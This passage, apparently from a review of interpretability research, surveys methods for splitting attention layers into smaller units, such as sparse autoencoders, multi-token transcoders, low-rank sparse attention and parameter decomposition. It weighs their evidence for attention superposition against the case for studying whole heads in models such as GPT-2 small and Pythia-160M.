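Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later toy model that was closer to the usual picture of superposition. Researchers generated five "true" heads with random weights and trained a model to imitate them with only two heads. The model could mix the five attention patterns, and the five sets of OV weights, in any proportions. The five heads ended up in a regular geometric arrangement, much as features do when they share too few neurons. This arrangement generally required sparse OV circuits, with most entries at zero. The model was also given the attention patterns, while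 a real head computes its own from queries and keys.

Luger and colleagues doubt that these toy models capture anything that happens in real heads. In May 2026, they suspected that attention superposition exists but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. They hope to find a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when one looks at several together. The best evidence so far comes from attempts to replace heads with other units.

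### Splitting what a layer writes

The main proposals differ in which part of an attention layer they divide:

| Method | What it splits | What it leaves whole |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | The layer's combined output | Attention patterns |
| Multi-token transcoder | The information that moves between positions | The heads' attention patterns, which it mixes |
| Low-rank sparse attention | What the layer reads and writes | QK circuits as large as a head's, shared by groups of units |
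| Parameter decomposition | Every weight matrix | Nothing, but researchers must work out which pieces act together |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the concatenated z vectors of all the heads in a layer. Each direction, or feature, has a slice for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes.

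In `gelu-2l`, one of Nanda's toy models, researchers found a feature that predicts "board" by induction. It is active at the second "black" in "blackboard … black". In a million tokens, it missed 68 cases, often because a stronger match pointed to another token. The researchers found hundreds of similar features for other tokens.

They then looked at the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate relies on human judgement about a small sample of features, but a separate test on head 10.2 supported it. Removing that head did more damage than removing any other head in its layer on two unrelated tasks, copying a digit from earlier in the text and completing a web address.

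The features also revealed a difference between two induction heads. Head 5.5 does induction when only the current token matches, while head 5.1 mostly needs a match of two or more tokens. On random tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the expected token rose from less than 0.3 with a single match to over 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5's was already 0.7 with a single match. The researchers then took ordinary text with longer matches and replaced the token before the current one with a random token. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

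Kissane and colleagues also answered a question about indirect objects that Wang and colleagues had left open. In the sentence about Mary and John at the store, the induction heads pass on some kind of information about the repeated name's position. The autoencoder features suggested that this information is whether the name first came before or after "and". To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. Relative to setting these outputs to zero, changing all the names and adding text in two places preserved 93% of the logit difference, while changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

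An autoencoder of this kind does not explain why a head attends where it does. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multi-token transcoders, which at least show where the information came from. Each transcoder feature detects something at an earlier position, moves it using a fixed mixture of the layer's own attention patterns, and writes one direction at the current position.

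In an 18-layer model, the induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often used nearly the same mixture of heads. To test for attention superposition, the researchers restricted each feature to one head. The restricted transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and they linked seemingly unrelated tokens more often. The researchers described this as a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition, though they wrote "significant evidence" in their summary. A mixture of patterns can also fit better simply because it has more parameters. Jermyn and Luger worked on both this study and HeadVis, so the caution in HeadVis comes partly from the same people.

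### Thousands of small heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with a wider one made of many small heads. For Pythia-160M, each replacement layer has about 6,000 heads, trained to reproduce the output of the original 12. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction, and only 64 are active at any position. The small heads share QK circuits in groups of 64.

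Some of the small heads respond when the previous token is "make", or "can" or "could". Others do induction only for surnames or only in Italian. One does induction for the word "you". Its QK circuit is a narrow version of the two-head account, in which the key also represents that the attended token is "you". It works mainly for words that often come before "you", such as "with" and "thank".

The output of the "you" head came about equally from two of the original heads, 5.0 and 5.7. He and colleagues measured this for every small head. About half drew at least 90% of their output from one original head, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. (The paper's main text puts the share that is spread over several heads at about 25%, but the detailed count gives about half.)

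These figures are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Both 5.0 and 5.7 are induction heads, and any head that copies whatever it attends to will copy "you" among other words, so a unit that handles only "you" will draw on both heads even if each head can be understood separately.

Researchers have also learned little from the method about how heads work together. After replacing the attention layers and MLPs in a two-layer model, He and colleagues traced an induction circuit, but their early attempts to find small heads linked by Q- or K-composition failed.

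### One previous-token mechanism in several heads

Parameter decomposition divides the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters as a sum of simple pieces, plus a small remainder. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. They trained the pieces with the aim that only a few would be needed on any given text and the others could be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage.

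The query weights of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single piece can affect several heads. In one head, the attention score between positions i and j becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

Σ_{c,c′} (x_i · v_c) (u_cᵀ R u_{c′}) (v_{c′} · x_j)

Here c is a query piece and c′ is a key piece. The vector v is what a piece reads from the residual stream, u is what it adds to this head's query or key, and R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. Only the middle factor depends on distance.

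Head 1.1 is the model's clearest previous-token head, but it gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in its layer also attend there. Much of this behaviour comes from one query piece, active on 96.7% of tokens, and one key piece, active on 99.8%. In several heads, the pair's middle factor is largest at short distances. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution to the scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly.

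The same query piece also pairs with a key piece that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This pair makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head. Head 1.1 takes part in both behaviours, and each behaviour involves several heads, so both parts of the objection to studying single heads apply.

This is good evidence that one mechanism can span several heads, but it is not quite the confirmed example that Luger and colleagues wanted, because attention to the previous token is easy to recognise in each head separately. Bushnaq and colleagues reserve "superposition" for layers that spread several computations over a smaller number of heads. They found weak signs that the heads read different parts of the residual stream. If so, several heads might be attending to the same token to carry more information from it.

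The work does not cover how pieces interact across attention layers, so it has no equivalent account of induction in this model. Earlier work with a related method identified induction heads in a transformer trained on a toy induction task.

### The case for keeping heads

A head exists in the model before anyone analyses it, so two researchers who study GPT-2 small will find the same 144 heads, and either can remove one exactly. Learned units, by contrast, depend on choices such as the size of the dictionary. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders larger dictionaries, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, because the transcoders split existing features into narrower ones. Their own method avoided this splitting and used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces whatever the limit.

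Most replacements are also approximate. When Kissane and colleagues put their autoencoders' reconstructions into GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, they recovered 76% to 99% of the performance lost by zeroing that layer's output. In one comparison, He and colleagues' small heads left about 11% of the variation in a layer's output unexplained.

The smaller units may be too small for studying induction. An induction head that can copy any token applies one rule, but a method whose units each write a single direction splits it into hundreds of features, such as "board is next" and "you is next". Luger and colleagues think such behaviours might be better understood whole. However, no single size seems right for every behaviour. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features that used similar mixtures of heads, the groups ranged smoothly in size, with no gap between narrow and broad behaviours.

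Attention patterns have been especially hard to divide. He and colleagues' small heads performed much worse when their QK circuits had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, or when there were fewer separate QK circuits than original heads. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional features, but could not reproduce the patterns faithfully with a reasonable number of features. About a thousand induction features, including some that matched surnames, contributed nearly all of the reconstruction.

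Finer methods can also confirm what researchers learned by studying whole heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applied another form of parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small's circuit for identifying indirect objects. The pieces inside heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.6 fitted the heads' existing labels of duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover head, respectively. In head 9.6, one piece made women's names more likely and men's names less likely, but no piece was specific to "Mary".

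Luger and colleagues study attention heads as a stand-in for units that nobody has yet identified. They expect those units to look roughly like heads, perhaps with a different number of dimensions. The line-width head would probably split into three such units, while the answer-selection head might remain a single unit.
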